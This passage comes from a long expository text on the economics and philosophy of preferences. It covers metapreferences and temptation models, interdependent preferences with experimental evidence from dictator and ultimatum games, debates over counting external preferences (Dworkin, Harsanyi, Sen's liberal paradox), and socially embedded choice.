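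Changes in choice are also weaker evidence than Hirschman's rule may suggest. A smoker who quits may have acted on a long-standing wish, or he may have had flu and lost his taste for tobacco. The case for a metapreference is stronger if he said beforehand that he wished he didn't want to smoke, and if he still finds cigarettes attractive. Even then, Mele, whom Ji also cites on this point, objects that a person who turns down cake may just be settling a conflict between two first-order desires, for cake and for a slimmer body.

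In *“Good and Bad” (not “Good or Bad”)*, Heap (2016) argues that a growing body of experiments broadly supports Hirschman, particularly the idea that people's preferences change when they reflect. This is good evidence against treating tastes as fixed, but less direct evidence of metapreferences, since someone who reflects may simply notice something about the options that she had overlooked.

Bianchi thinks that Hirschman separated the two levels too sharply, because if tastes are beyond argument, it is hard to see how anyone becomes dissatisfied with them. She finds part of an answer in his earlier book *Shifting Involvements* (1982), where he attributes this dissatisfaction to disappointment. People buy a car or a refrigerator and enjoy it at first, but the pleasure fades into comfort that they take for granted. They may then start to wonder whether they should want such things so much.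 On this account, a metapreference can grow out of ordinary experience with ordinary preferences, so an observer can look for signs of disappointment before any choice changes.

### Layers and large numbers

We can know what a person prefers without knowing which preferences she would prefer to have. A smoker can prefer to smoke tonight whether or not he approves of that preference. If we had to know a person's second-order preferences first, we would by the same reasoning have to know her third-order preferences before those, and so on without end. This regress would arise if "preference" meant a preference that its owner endorses at every level, but in the standard theory it means only a ranking of options. The levels also seem to run out quickly. Many people can say whether they would like to want fewer cigarettes, but hardly anyone has a view about whether to want to want to want fewer.

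The number of possible metapreferences can look just as discouraging. Three options have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 strict orderings, and there are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways to rank those six. But an observer does not have to test 720 candidates one at a time. If the woman with the free evenings has a strict ranking of the six orderings, ten well-chosen comparisons will always find it:

1. Pair off the six orderings and ask which of each pair she would rather have. This takes three questions.
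2. Rank the three winners, which takes at most three more.
3. The ordering that lost to the lowest winner must come below it, so four orderings now form a chain.
4. Take the ordering that lost to the top winner. It belongs somewhere among the lower three in the chain, and two questions will place it if the first is about the middle one.
5. The last ordering lost to the second winner. It has at most three others below that winner to fit among, so two questions will place it too.

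Nine questions would not always be enough, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2⁹ = 512 possibilities.

The number of possible orderings does become unmanageable as options are added. Ten options have 3,628,800 orderings, and ranking all of them would take more than 70 million comparisons. But it is hard to believe that anyone memorizes such a ranking, and a simple rule could generate one. Ji derives a rule that gives each option a number for how good it would ideally be to prefer it. To score an ordering, the rule takes the option the person would choose from each pair and adds up the ideal values of those choices. Suppose the woman's ideal values are 3 for running, 2 for reading and 1 for television. Her six possible characters then score as follows.

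| Ordering, best first | Running or reading | Running or television | Reading or television | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, reading, television | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Running, television, reading | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Reading, running, television | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Reading, television, running | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Television, running, reading | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Television, reading, running | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

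Her present ordering ranks last. With this rule, three numbers replace the ten questions, and ten numbers would be enough for ten options. The rule assumes that every pair of options matters equally. She might reject this assumption if she is often torn between reading and television but never thinks of running.

The hard part of the ten questions is knowing what would count as a true answer to any of them, not doing the arithmetic. An experimenter can offer someone tea or coffee and see which they take, but he cannot offer them a choice of character. If he asks the woman which character she would rather have, she may say what sounds admirable. If the smoker pays for hypnosis, that is stronger evidence than his word, but it may show only that he wants healthy lungs.

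The philosopher Sören Halldén suggested in 1980 that choices between ordinary gambles could reveal which of their own preferences people value more. In his thought experiment, as Ji describes it, a patient faces brain surgery that will leave him unable to tell either water from petrol or orange juice from grape juice, and the surgeon lets him choose which. He will obviously want to go on preferring water to petrol. Halldén explained this by proposing that the value of a preference is the difference in utility between the two things. Suppose the patient's utilities are 10 for orange juice, 9 for grape juice, 8 for water and 0 for petrol. The difference is 8 between water and petrol, but only 1 between orange juice and grape juice. An experimenter can find out which difference is larger by offering the patient a choice between two coin tosses. A toss between water and grape juice has an average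 utility of 8.5, and a toss between orange juice and petrol has an average of 5. The patient will choose the first toss exactly when the difference between water and petrol is the larger one.

Ji reports that a 1981 study by Sahlin supported this link between gambles and preferences among preferences. But the method measures how much a person would mind losing a preference he already has and approves of. As Ji points out, it cannot represent an ideal that differs from the person's own ranking, such as the smoker's.

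### Choosing the menu

The smoker can also act before his craving arrives, for instance by leaving his cigarettes at home. Economists call a set of available options a "menu", and they study choices between menus as well as choices from them. David Kreps analysed people who want a larger menu because they don't yet know what they will want, while Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) analysed people who want a smaller one because they expect to be tempted.

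In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, which Ji restates, each option x has a value u(x), which is what it is worth when nothing else is available, and a temptation value v(x). The value of a menu M is

W(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x),

where each maximum is over the options in M. The first term picks out what the person will choose, and the second subtracts the strongest temptation on the menu. Suppose a woman is deciding where to have lunch. A salad has u = 4 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 1 and v = 2.

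| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Salad and burger | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Burger only | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a woman always orders salad when a café serves it, even if it also serves burgers. She still prefers a café that serves only salad, because resisting a burger lowers her utility by 2. An observer can discover this preference by seeing which café she picks, but not by seeing only what she eats for lunch.

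The lower two rows show whether she expects to resist. If the burger's temptation were 4 instead of 2, she would give in, since 1 + 4 is more than 4 + 0. The menu with both dishes would then be worth 5 − 4 = 1, the same as the burger alone. So if she strictly prefers the menu with both dishes to the burger alone, she expects to resist.

The theory depends on a condition called set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu that combines them must be no better than A and no worse than B. Kreps's diners violate this condition, because someone who can't predict whether she will want soup or salad will value a menu with both more highly than a menu with only one. Real people presumably both fear temptation and want flexibility. If the woman chooses the salad café, her fear of temptation outweighs her wish for flexibility, but if she chooses the larger café, burgers may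 still tempt her.

It is also unclear whether these choices reveal a metapreference. Both u and v rank lunches rather than kinds of person to be. The woman may avoid burgers because she expects them to make lunch unpleasant, and have no wish to be a person who doesn't like them.

Ji gives the same formula a second interpretation, in which v means almost the opposite. We can rewrite the value of the menu as the highest value of u(x) + [v(x) − max v]. Let u be what the person enjoys and v be what she thinks she ought to prefer. The bracket is then the guilt she feels at falling short of the best thing she could have done. Suppose that an evening at home has u = 4 and v = 0, and that visiting a sick uncle has u = 1 and v = 2. These are the numbers for the salad and the burger, so the menus again have values of 4, 2 and 1. She will stay at home if she can, and she hopes nobody will ask her to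 visit. She ranks the menus exactly as the woman avoiding temptation does, although she is avoiding a duty.

### Evidence from commitment

Ji cites experiments, including one by Dana, Cain and Dawes in 2006, in which people avoided an opportunity to be generous. He also cites studies which suggest that people sometimes like to face temptation, because resisting it improves their opinion of themselves. In a 2014 experiment by Bartling, Fehr and Herz, people valued the right to decide beyond the benefits it brought them. A person's willingness to restrict her own choices therefore reflects her fear of giving in, minus the pride she would take in resisting and the value she puts on deciding for herself.

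Careless answers add another difficulty. Carrera and co-authors found that take-up of commitment contracts partly reflects noise. Suppose that a gym offers 100 members a contract under which they lose £50 unless they come at least 12 times in a month, and 30 of them sign. If 40 of the 100 decide more or less at random, about 20 of them will sign, so only about 10 of the 30 signatures come from people who wanted the contract to restrain their lazier selves.

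Experimenters can check this by also offering the opposite contract, under which members lose £50 if they come 12 times or more. Few people should want to commit to exercising less. If 20 people sign it too, most of the demand for the first contract was probably noise. The check is imperfect, since a member with a bad knee might have a reason to sign the second contract. But without it, an experimenter who counts signatures will overestimate how many people have conflicting preferences.

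### Pride in a choice

Ji's own theory tries to separate the value of choosing well from the value of what one gets. It involves two characters, Bob, who chooses, and Amy, who judges his choices, and they may be one person. For the moment Amy does not care what Bob ends up with. She cares only what he was willing to give up for it. If Bob chooses x from menu A, the value of his act to her is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

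Here v measures how good it would ideally be to prefer each option, and r(A) is a reference option on the menu against which she judges Bob. When a menu has only one option, that option is the reference, so the act has a value of zero and Bob, who gave nothing up, deserves neither credit nor blame.

The formula's main assumption is that, from any two menus, Bob could make choices that Amy would value equally. In other words, a person can choose well from a bad menu and badly from a good one. Ji gives the example of an investor looking for a partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when the alternative was $30. The first is the better prospect, even though the second got more money. If v is the number of dollars and the reference is the worse option on each menu, the first candidate scores 10 − 0 = 10 and the second scores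 20 − 20 = 0. If the reference is the better option, they score 0 and −10.

The choice of reference determines what Amy can feel. If she always compares Bob with the most ideal option, his best possible score is zero, so she may feel guilt but never pride. If she compares him with the least ideal option, she may feel pride but never guilt. Ji thinks that neither extreme is realistic, because nobody is proud of choosing clean water over polluted water. He therefore lets the reference depend on what Amy expects Bob to want. If u is the preference that she expects of him, the value of the reference is

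v(r(A)) = max [v(x) + u(x)] − max u(x).

In what economists call a dictator game, a man must divide money between himself and a stranger. He expects himself to be selfish, so u is his own share. He would like to be generous, so v is the stranger's share. He can split the money evenly, 5 each, or take 6 and leave 4. Both options add up to 10 and the largest u is 6, so the reference has a value of 4. If he chooses the even split, his act is worth 5 − 4 = 1, so he can be a little proud.

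Now add a third option that gives each of them 7. The reference is worth 14 − 7 = 7, and if he takes the new option his act is worth 7 − 7 = 0. Anyone would have taken it, so he has nothing to be proud of. If he cared only about the quality of his choices, he would prefer not to have this option, although it is better for everybody. If he also cares about money, he will give it up only if he values his pride more than the money he would lose.

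This prediction is useful because the models of temptation that Ji discusses cannot produce it. They can explain why a person would remove a tempting option, or a noble option he would feel guilty about refusing, but not why he would remove an option that is both the most tempting and the best, and that he would certainly have chosen.

The theory also explains why metapreferences have been so hard to observe. While the menu stays the same, v(r(A)) is constant. If the smoker also cares about the pleasure of smoking, his choice then depends only on the sum of each option's pleasure and ideal value, and many different pairs of values have the same sum. Ji therefore traces much of the scepticism about metapreferences to examples like Jeffrey's smoker, who always chooses between the same two options, smoking and abstaining.

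Changing the menu helps, but choosing between menus can itself bring guilt or pride. A man who turns down the menu with 7 each has himself deprived the stranger of money, and he may feel bad about that instead of proud of his later fairness. So he may keep the option even though he would have been happier if someone else had removed it. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, whose work Ji describes, call this the non-comparability problem, and adding further stages doesn't remove it. They instead assign menus to people and ask them how much pride, guilt and other feelings they associate with each possible choice. They then use people's actual choices to estimate how much each feeling matters. This measure of welfare doesn't come from choices alone, but it relies on people to report their feelings accurately.

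Ji also proposes an experiment in which a player who wants only money picks the person who will divide it. The player sees what each candidate chose in an earlier game and from which menu. He should pick a candidate who chose the fair split over the selfish one rather than a candidate who chose 7 each, because choosing 7 each reveals nothing about fairness. This would test the theory's assumptions directly. But the player cares about other people's preferences in the way an employer cares about an applicant's honesty. His choices could satisfy every assumption without showing whether smokers wish they were different.

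Ji's definition has a similar gap. He defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one had it, and he explicitly distinguishes this from Frankfurt's desires about one's own state of mind. A smoker who abstains despite his cravings behaves as if he preferred abstaining, so he scores as well as a man with no cravings. But he wanted to stop wanting cigarettes, and he still wants them. The theory makes one part of a metapreference measurable, but evidence of the smoker's original wish has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from what he says.

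### When the two levels conflict

Suppose an observer has good evidence about both levels, and they conflict. The higher-order preference is not always the wiser one, even if it expresses what the person thinks on reflection. A man may love fast cars, wish that he didn't, and then decide that this wish is snobbery and is spoiling his fun. If higher levels always won, his third thought would override his second, and his love of fast cars would prevail again. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that second-order desires are still only desires, so bringing them into a conflict adds more competing desires without giving any of them special authority.

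Another philosopher, Donald Bruckner, argued in 2011 that second-order preferences should count alongside a person's other preferences, but that they bear on what to do only when an action would change or preserve a first-order preference. On this view, the smoker's metapreference gives him a reason to try hypnosis, which might remove his craving, but no additional reason to refuse the cigarette in front of him unless refusing it would weaken the habit. That seems right about a single cigarette, but a smoking habit is made up of single cigarettes, and the smoker may not be able to tell which refusals would weaken it.

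As with the shopkeeper's tea, the answer depends on who is asking. A tobacconist needs only the first-order preference, while a clinic that wants to know how many people would come for treatment needs the second-order one. Someone who wants to make the smoker better off has a harder decision. Ji gives the example of a mother who knows that if she tells her son to clean his room, he will play with his phone instead and feel guilty. If she cares about how he feels today, she should clean the room herself. If she thinks the guilt will help him grow up, she should tell him to clean it. Even if she knew everything about his preferences at both levels, she would still have to decide which of these goals to pursue.

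The adviser is in the same position. His client prefers the sure $2,400 but wishes she didn't. He can ask whether she wants him to invest according to her current preference or help her become more willing to take risks. Her answer will also be a preference, but it is the one that bears on what he should do.

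## Preferences about other people's preferences

The other obstacle to measurement that Lambert and colleagues mention is that a person's preferences can depend on the preferences or wellbeing of somebody else. Economists call such preferences interdependent. The mother in Ji's example cares whether her son cleans his room, but she also cares how he feels about it and what sort of adult he becomes.

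Several different attitudes go by this name. A father might have any of these towards his grown-up daughter:

- He cares what she gets. He wants her to have a warm flat, whether or not she would choose to spend her money on one.
- He cares whether her preferences are satisfied. If she would rather live in a cold flat and travel, he is glad when she travels.
- He cares what she prefers, or why. He hopes she will visit at Christmas because she wants to see him, and a visit out of duty would disappoint him.
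- He wants her to live by his ranking. He puts a steady job above acting, and wants her to take the steady job although she ranks them the other way round.

A father's preferences about what his daughter gets are no harder to measure than his taste for tea, since her flat is one more thing he can rank. An observer can also learn about his motives by offering him different gifts to give her. If he pays her heating bill but refuses to give her the same sum in cash, he probably cares about more than satisfying her preferences. But he may care only about her preferences and believe she would regret leaving the flat cold, so the observer also needs to know his beliefs, as in the pizzeria example.

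### Two people who care about each other

Caring whether someone's preferences are satisfied looks like a harder case, because the other person may care in return. Let x1 and x2 be the goods that two people receive, and let each person's utility include a share of the other's:

u1 = x1 + a·u2

u2 = x2 + b·u1

Suppose a and b are both 0.5, person 1 gets 10 units of goods, and person 2 gets 4. We start with 10 and 4 as their figures, then add half of each person's figure to the other's goods, which gives 12 and 9. Adding half of these new figures to the original 10 and 4 gives 14.5 and 10, and the next round gives 15 and 11.25. The steps shrink, and the figures approach 16 and 12, which solve both equations: 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16, and 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12.

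The equations stop giving sensible utilities when people care too much about each other. If a and b both equal 1, the equations reduce to u1 = 14 + u1, which has no solution. If both equal 2, the solution is u1 = −6 and u2 = −8, but it is perverse because giving person 1 an extra unit of goods lowers her utility from −6 to about −6.3.

Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when equations like these give each person a unique utility function over allocations, which are ways of dividing the goods. He shows that the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices covers the well-behaved systems. Roughly, it must be possible to choose units for the utilities so that the total weight each person puts on everyone else's utility is less than 1. For two people, this means ab must be less than 1. Person 1 can therefore care twice as much about person 2's utility as about her own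 goods, as long as person 2 puts a weight of less than 0.5 on her utility. In larger groups, the weights generally have to be smaller. Three friends who each give a weight of 0.5 to each of the others have no sensible solution, although any two of them would.

Bergstrom also extends the theory to an endless line of generations. If every parent weights their child's utility at 0.5, a woman's utility includes her child's goods at half weight, her grandchild's at a quarter and her great-grandchild's at an eighth, even if she has never thought about her great-grandchildren.

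So mutual concern need not lead to an endless regress. It does, however, create an identification problem. The general solution for person 1 is

u1 = (x1 + a·x2) / (1 − ab).

When ab is less than 1, dividing by 1 − ab does not change the order of allocations, so she ranks them by x1 + a·x2. If a is 0.5, she will give up one unit whenever person 2 gains more than two. Someone who did not care about person 2's happiness, but valued his goods half as much as her own, would make the same choices. Her choices also do not depend on b, so they do not show whether she thinks he cares about her.

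A third person can separate the two explanations. Let person 2 also care about person 3, with a weight of c, and let person 3 care only about her own goods, x3. Then u2 = x2 + b·u1 + c·x3, and the solution becomes

u1 = (x1 + a·x2 + ac·x3) / (1 − ab).

If a is 0.5 and c is 0.4, person 1 gives person 3's goods a weight of 0.2. She will give up one unit of her own goods if person 3 gains more than five, because that pleases person 2. Someone who cared only about person 2's goods would give up nothing for person 3.

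Person 1 might instead give person 3's goods a weight of 0.2 because she likes person 3. The observer can check this if persons 2 and 3 quarrel and c falls to zero. If person 1 was generous to person 3 for person 2's sake, her generosity should then stop; otherwise it should continue. This assumes that person 1 hears about the quarrel and does not take sides, and that her gifts were not just saving person 2 money.

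### Preferences that depend on preferences

The equations describe people who care how well somebody else is doing, but people who care what somebody else is like are harder to describe. For example, a woman might be generous only to generous people. Whether she will be generous to her neighbour then depends on whether he is generous. If he is also generous only to generous people, that depends on whether she is.

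*The Canonical Type Space for Interdependent Preferences* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) describes people whose preferences depend on each other's, without circular definitions. It constructs a space of "types", where a type describes a person's preferences and how they respond to the types of others. The description starts with what someone might prefer when we know nothing about the people around her, then adds how her preferences vary with what the others might prefer, and continues in this way through further levels. The theory does not explicitly deal with people who are unsure of each other's types.

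It also has to assume that different types differ at some level. In a village of Reds and Blues, for example, each group might be generous to its own members and mean to the other's, with no badge or other feature to tell them apart. At the first level, Reds and Blues are both generous to some people and mean to others. At the second level, everyone they are generous or mean to also fits that description, so the two types still look the same. No higher level separates them either, although anyone in the village could see who is generous to whom.

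Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi (2017), in *Interdependent preferences and strategic distinguishability*, allow people to be uncertain about what others prefer. The first level of their hierarchy is a person's ranking of lotteries. The second is her ranking of plans whose outcome depends on other people's first-level preferences, such as "wine if he prefers wine, and beer otherwise". Later levels rank plans that depend on more and more of the other people's hierarchies.

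They then ask when an observer can tell two types apart by making them play a game. The game, or "mechanism", has a finite number of moves, and its rules turn the moves into outcomes. They prove that some mechanism guarantees different behaviour from two types if and only if the types' hierarchies differ.

For example, suppose one woman is generous to everybody and another only to generous people. Both are fairly sure that their neighbour is generous, so both would share £10 with him if an experimenter asked them to decide. But now suppose the neighbour first decides in private whether to share some money with a stranger. Each woman then chooses between sharing with him regardless of what he did and sharing with him only if he shared. They will choose differently as long as each thinks he might have kept the money.

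The theorem means that an endless hierarchy does not by itself make preferences impossible to measure, since any difference in the hierarchy would affect behaviour in some game. But that game may be long or hard to play. The theorem also assumes that people maximise expected utility, which people with Allais's pattern of choices do not. It further assumes that players work out what others will do, knowing that the others are doing the same. Real players may fail to do this, and an observer could then mistake poor reasoning for an unusual preference.

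Suppose a woman offers more for a painting when she learns that a friend likes it. She may take his opinion as evidence that the painting is good, or she may enjoy owning things he admires. Bergemann and colleagues cover both cases, calling the first reason informational and the second psychological. The "only if" half of the theorem implies that no mechanism can separate the two reasons if they produce the same rankings at every level. The bets on the weather raised the same problem, with the rain in place of the friend's opinion.

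### Consistent giving

Most experiments study how people divide money, which is much simpler than a full hierarchy. The encyclopedia entry *Preferences, Interdependent* gives a general formula in which the part of a person's utility that concerns others has a weight between −1 and 1. A weight of zero means self-interest, a constant positive weight means altruism, and a constant negative one means envy. The weight can also depend on who has more, so that the same person is altruistic toward people who have less than she does and envious of people who have more.

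Any such formula can fit a real person only if her giving is consistent. Andreoni and Miller tested this in *Giving According to GARP* (2002) with 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens between herself and an anonymous partner in eight or eleven problems. A token might be worth 3 points to the student if she kept it but 1 point to her partner if she passed it on, or the other way round. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out the result of one randomly chosen problem.

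The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends the weak axiom to chains of choices. A student would violate it by making the following two choices. She first gets 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her if she holds it or 1 point to her partner if she passes it. She holds 5, which gives her 15 points and her partner 35. She then gets another 40 tokens, now worth 1 point held and 3 passed, and holds 35, which gives her 35 points and her partner 15.

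A participant gave her partner many points when doing so took a lot from her own total, and few when it took little. In the first problem, she chose 15 points for herself and 35 for her partner, although she could have had 36 and left 28. In the second, she chose 35 for herself and 15 for her partner, although she could have had 28 and left 36. Each time, she passed up an option that gave both people more than her choice in the other problem. No utility function that rises with both people's points can explain the two choices together.

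Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the axioms, and for 14 of those, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violations. Andreoni and Miller considered the violations serious for three students, or 1.7%. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated people who chose at random violated the axioms over eight problems, and 95% did over eleven.

The students were consistent in very different ways. Forty kept everything, 25 always gave both people the same number of points, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more points from it. The other 100 were close to one of these three patterns. *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2000) reports a similar split in a study of 141 people by Andreoni and Vesterlund, who classed 44% as selfish, 35% as egalitarian and 21% as maximising the total.

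Some people will also give up money to make others poorer. Andreoni and Miller told 34 students how many points they and their partner would get, and let them choose the value of a point, from 0 to 10 cents. If the student had 10 points and the partner had 130, a value of 10 cents paid them $1 and $13, while a value of 6 cents paid them 60 cents and $7.80. Students chose the maximum 88% of the time, but eight of the 34 chose less than 10 cents in some problems, mostly when their partner was ahead. Only four of those eight made choices that fit a well-behaved preference.

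These results are strong evidence that concern for what others get can be measured in the same way as a taste for tea, at least in one fixed setting. To see how far the results extend, Andreoni and Miller fitted utility functions to the different types of student and used them to predict other people's behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Andreoni and Miller predicted a cooperation rate of 6% to 22% for this game, and the rate in an earlier experiment had averaged 20%.

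The predictions were less accurate for public goods games, in which players pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. They roughly matched what people paid in the first round, but by the last round people paid much less. Fehr and Schmidt ask why someone with a stable concern for others would cut back, and answer that many people cooperate only while others do, and stop when they see selfish players taking advantage. They also warn that giving in these simple division tasks is fragile. In one experiment everybody gave something, while in others about 90% of people gave nothing. This difference may have as much to do with the norms people perceive as with how much they care about others.

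### What the other person could have done

If people respond to what others do, they may also respond to why others do it. Researchers can test this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the division or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Responders reject offers of less than a fifth of the money 40% to 60% of the time.

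Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, gave the proposer a choice between two offers. One was always 8 for himself and 2 for the responder, and the other varied between versions of the game.

| Proposer's alternative (proposer/responder) | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

A responder offered an 8/2 split always chooses between getting 2 while the proposer gets 8 and both getting nothing. If she ranked outcomes only by who gets what, the offer he could have made instead would make no difference. Yet people rejected the 8/2 split about five times as often when the proposer could have split the money evenly as when he could have kept it all.

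Responders seem to infer a proposer's preferences from his choices, as economists do. A proposer who picks 8/2 over 5/5 has shown that he would rather have more money than be fair, while one who picks 8/2 over 10/0 has given up 2 for the responder's benefit. But intentions do not explain every rejection, because 18% of responders rejected 8/2 even when the proposer had no choice. Falk and colleagues conclude that a model must include both the division and the intention behind it to fit the data.

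Another experiment by the same three economists, which Fehr and Schmidt describe, separates the wish to punish from the wish to reduce a gap. The proposer chose between 5/5 and 8/2. When rejection left both players with nothing, 56% of responders rejected 8/2. In a second version, rejection took 2 from each player, leaving the proposer with 6 and the responder with 0. The gap was 6 either way, but 19% still rejected the offer, giving up their 2 to hurt the proposer. This suggests that roughly a third of the rejections in the first version came from a desire to punish.

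Experimenters can also remove intentions by choosing the first move at random. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, cite an experiment in which people responded much less strongly to the same kind or unkind act when it was chosen at random. The evidence is clearer for unkindness than for kindness. In an experiment by Charness that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, workers put in more effort for higher wages even when the wage was set at random, and they worked no harder for a generous wage when an employer had chosen it.

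People have preferences about each other's motives, and experimenters can detect them by changing one thing at a time. This counts against the claim that such preferences make measurement prohibitively hard. However, the experiments mostly measure how often a group of people rejects an offer. To find out how much one responder cares about a proposer's reasons, experimenters would need many more decisions from her, and she might behave differently once she saw what they were looking for.

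### Whether preferences about others should count

Anyone who adds up preferences to decide what is best for a group must also decide which preferences to count, even if all of them can be measured perfectly. A father who wants his daughter to take a steady job has a definite preference, but it is not obvious that a planner should give it any weight.

In the equations for mutual concern, suppose that person 1 cares about person 2 with a weight of 0.5, that person 2 does not care about person 1, and that their utilities are on a common scale. The sum of their utilities is then x1 + 1.5·x2. A planner who maximises this sum will give every spare unit to person 2, simply because person 1's concern for him is not returned.

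In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern how others should fare. He thought it was unfair to count external preferences. One of his examples is a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 residents want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 want neither for themselves but admire swimmers. The theatre wins by 45 to 40 on personal preferences, but the pool wins by 55 to 45 if the admirers count. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the swimmers get their way partly through other people's good opinion of them. He was more worried about the reverse case, in which people lose out because others despise them.

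The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody in such a town counts twice. Each of the 15 admirers has one preference and gets one vote, and ignoring that vote would mean not counting them at all. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin's objection can still hold. Dworkin was troubled that a person's share should depend on how popular she is, which happens even when everyone has exactly one vote.

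Dworkin's proposal also requires someone to sort the two kinds of preference, and he accepted that this is often impossible. A white law student may prefer a segregated law school because he enjoys the company of white classmates. This preference is about his own life, but he has it only because he is prejudiced against other people. Dworkin concluded that no voting system could filter out external preferences, and that individual rights should instead block the decisions those preferences are most likely to have influenced.

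John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, at first wanted to exclude only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In a 1977 essay, he argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. Without some rule of this kind, utilitarianism could justify any harm that enough people enjoyed. If a beating lowers its victim's utility by 100 units and raises each spectator's by 1 unit, an audience of 101 is enough to make it an improvement.

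Some utilitarians would rather count every preference and rely on the victim's suffering to outweigh the spectators' pleasure, as it usually would. Harsanyi's rule does not depend on the size of the audience, but it is hard to apply because the planner would have to know people's motives, which cannot be inferred from their choices alone. The students who lowered the value of a point when their partner was ahead may have been envious, or they may have objected to an unfair division. The responders who paid 2 to take 2 from the proposer may have been malicious, or they may have thought that he deserved it.

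Harsanyi later concluded that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including kind ones. This removes the need to tell envy from fairness, but it also means ignoring a father's wish that his sick daughter recover. His own distress would still count because it is part of his life. But if an interviewer asks what he would pay for her treatment, his answer will reflect both his distress and his concern for her, without showing how much of the sum is due to each.

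A theorem Sen published in 1970 shows that preferences about other people's lives can also conflict with individual freedom. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, whom he calls Prude and Lewd. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread.

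| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man is free to decide whether he himself reads the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so if society respects preferences that everyone shares, Prude reading it must be better than Lewd reading it. These rankings form a cycle in which every outcome is worse than some other.

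Sen proved that no rule can always avoid such cycles if it accepts every possible set of individual preferences, follows unanimous preferences, and gives each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options. The cycle in this example arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If Prude cared only about his own reading, he would prefer not to read the book, whether or not Lewd read it, and the two men would no longer agree that Prude should read it rather than Lewd.

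Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights should not be part of a social ranking. On his view, Prude and Lewd each decide what to read, and society ranks only the options their decisions leave open. Lewd then reads the book and Prude does not, although both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd did not. Allan Gibbard proposed letting people trade their rights away, so that Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promised not to. Sen doubted that this would help much. Someone would have to check that Prude was really reading and that Lewd was not, and people who care about privacy might not want to enforce such a contract.

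Sen's own solution was to give less weight to unanimity. Lewd may want Prude to read the book and still think that Prude's reading is none of his business. If so, he has a preference that he does not want society to count, and without it the two men's agreement no longer determines society's choice. A planner who wanted to respect this would have to ask Lewd which of his preferences to use, because his ranking of the three outcomes does not show it.

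## Choices whose meaning depends on the social setting

Andreoni and Miller's students made consistent choices about giving money away, but always while dividing tokens with an anonymous partner. In ordinary life, the motive for the same act can depend on who is present. A man who buys a round of drinks may be feeling generous, or he may owe his friends a round, or his boss may be at the table. An observer who knows only that he could have kept his money cannot tell his reason for spending it.

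A choice is socially embedded when the choice, or what it shows, depends on relations, norms and expectations among people. In *Economic Action and Social Structure*, Granovetter (1985) argues that most behaviour is closely tied to networks of personal relations, and that social scientists miss this in two opposite ways. Economists usually leave these relations out, while others treat society as a set of norms that people absorb and then follow automatically. On both views, the people around someone have no influence at the moment she decides. Granovetter (2005) later defined the social embeddedness of the economy as the extent to which economic action depends on actions or institutions that are not economic in content, goals or processes.

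For example, a builder might pay one electrician more than the going rate because he once came out at midnight to save a job for her, but haggle with all the others. An observer would have to know their history to predict this, because it doesn't follow from her taste in electrical work or from a general norm of loyalty.

The strong thesis about social embedding is that a choice shows a preference only relative to a relation, role or norm, so nobody can infer a preference from the options alone. Granovetter's account of embeddedness still explains behaviour by people's goals. He calls rational action a good working hypothesis, and says that behaviour which looks irrational often makes sense once we know the person's situation. A manager who fights with other departments over internal prices may cost his firm money, but he may also be protecting his position. People want approval, status and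 power as well as income. An observer therefore needs more evidence than economists usually collect, but there may still be a preference to find.

### The last apple

The best-known argument for the strong thesis is about manners. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote Sen's version of the case, in which x is taking nothing, y is taking one apple and z is taking the other. Writing C for what she chooses from a menu, her choices are

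C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

According to *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009), such choices break a rule called Chernoff's condition. If a person chooses x and rejects y from menu A, she must not choose y from a larger menu B that includes everything on A. An extra option may be better than x, but it should not make y better than x. The guest breaks this rule when she takes nothing (x) rather than an apple (y) if there is one apple, but takes an apple if there are two, although she could still have taken nothing.

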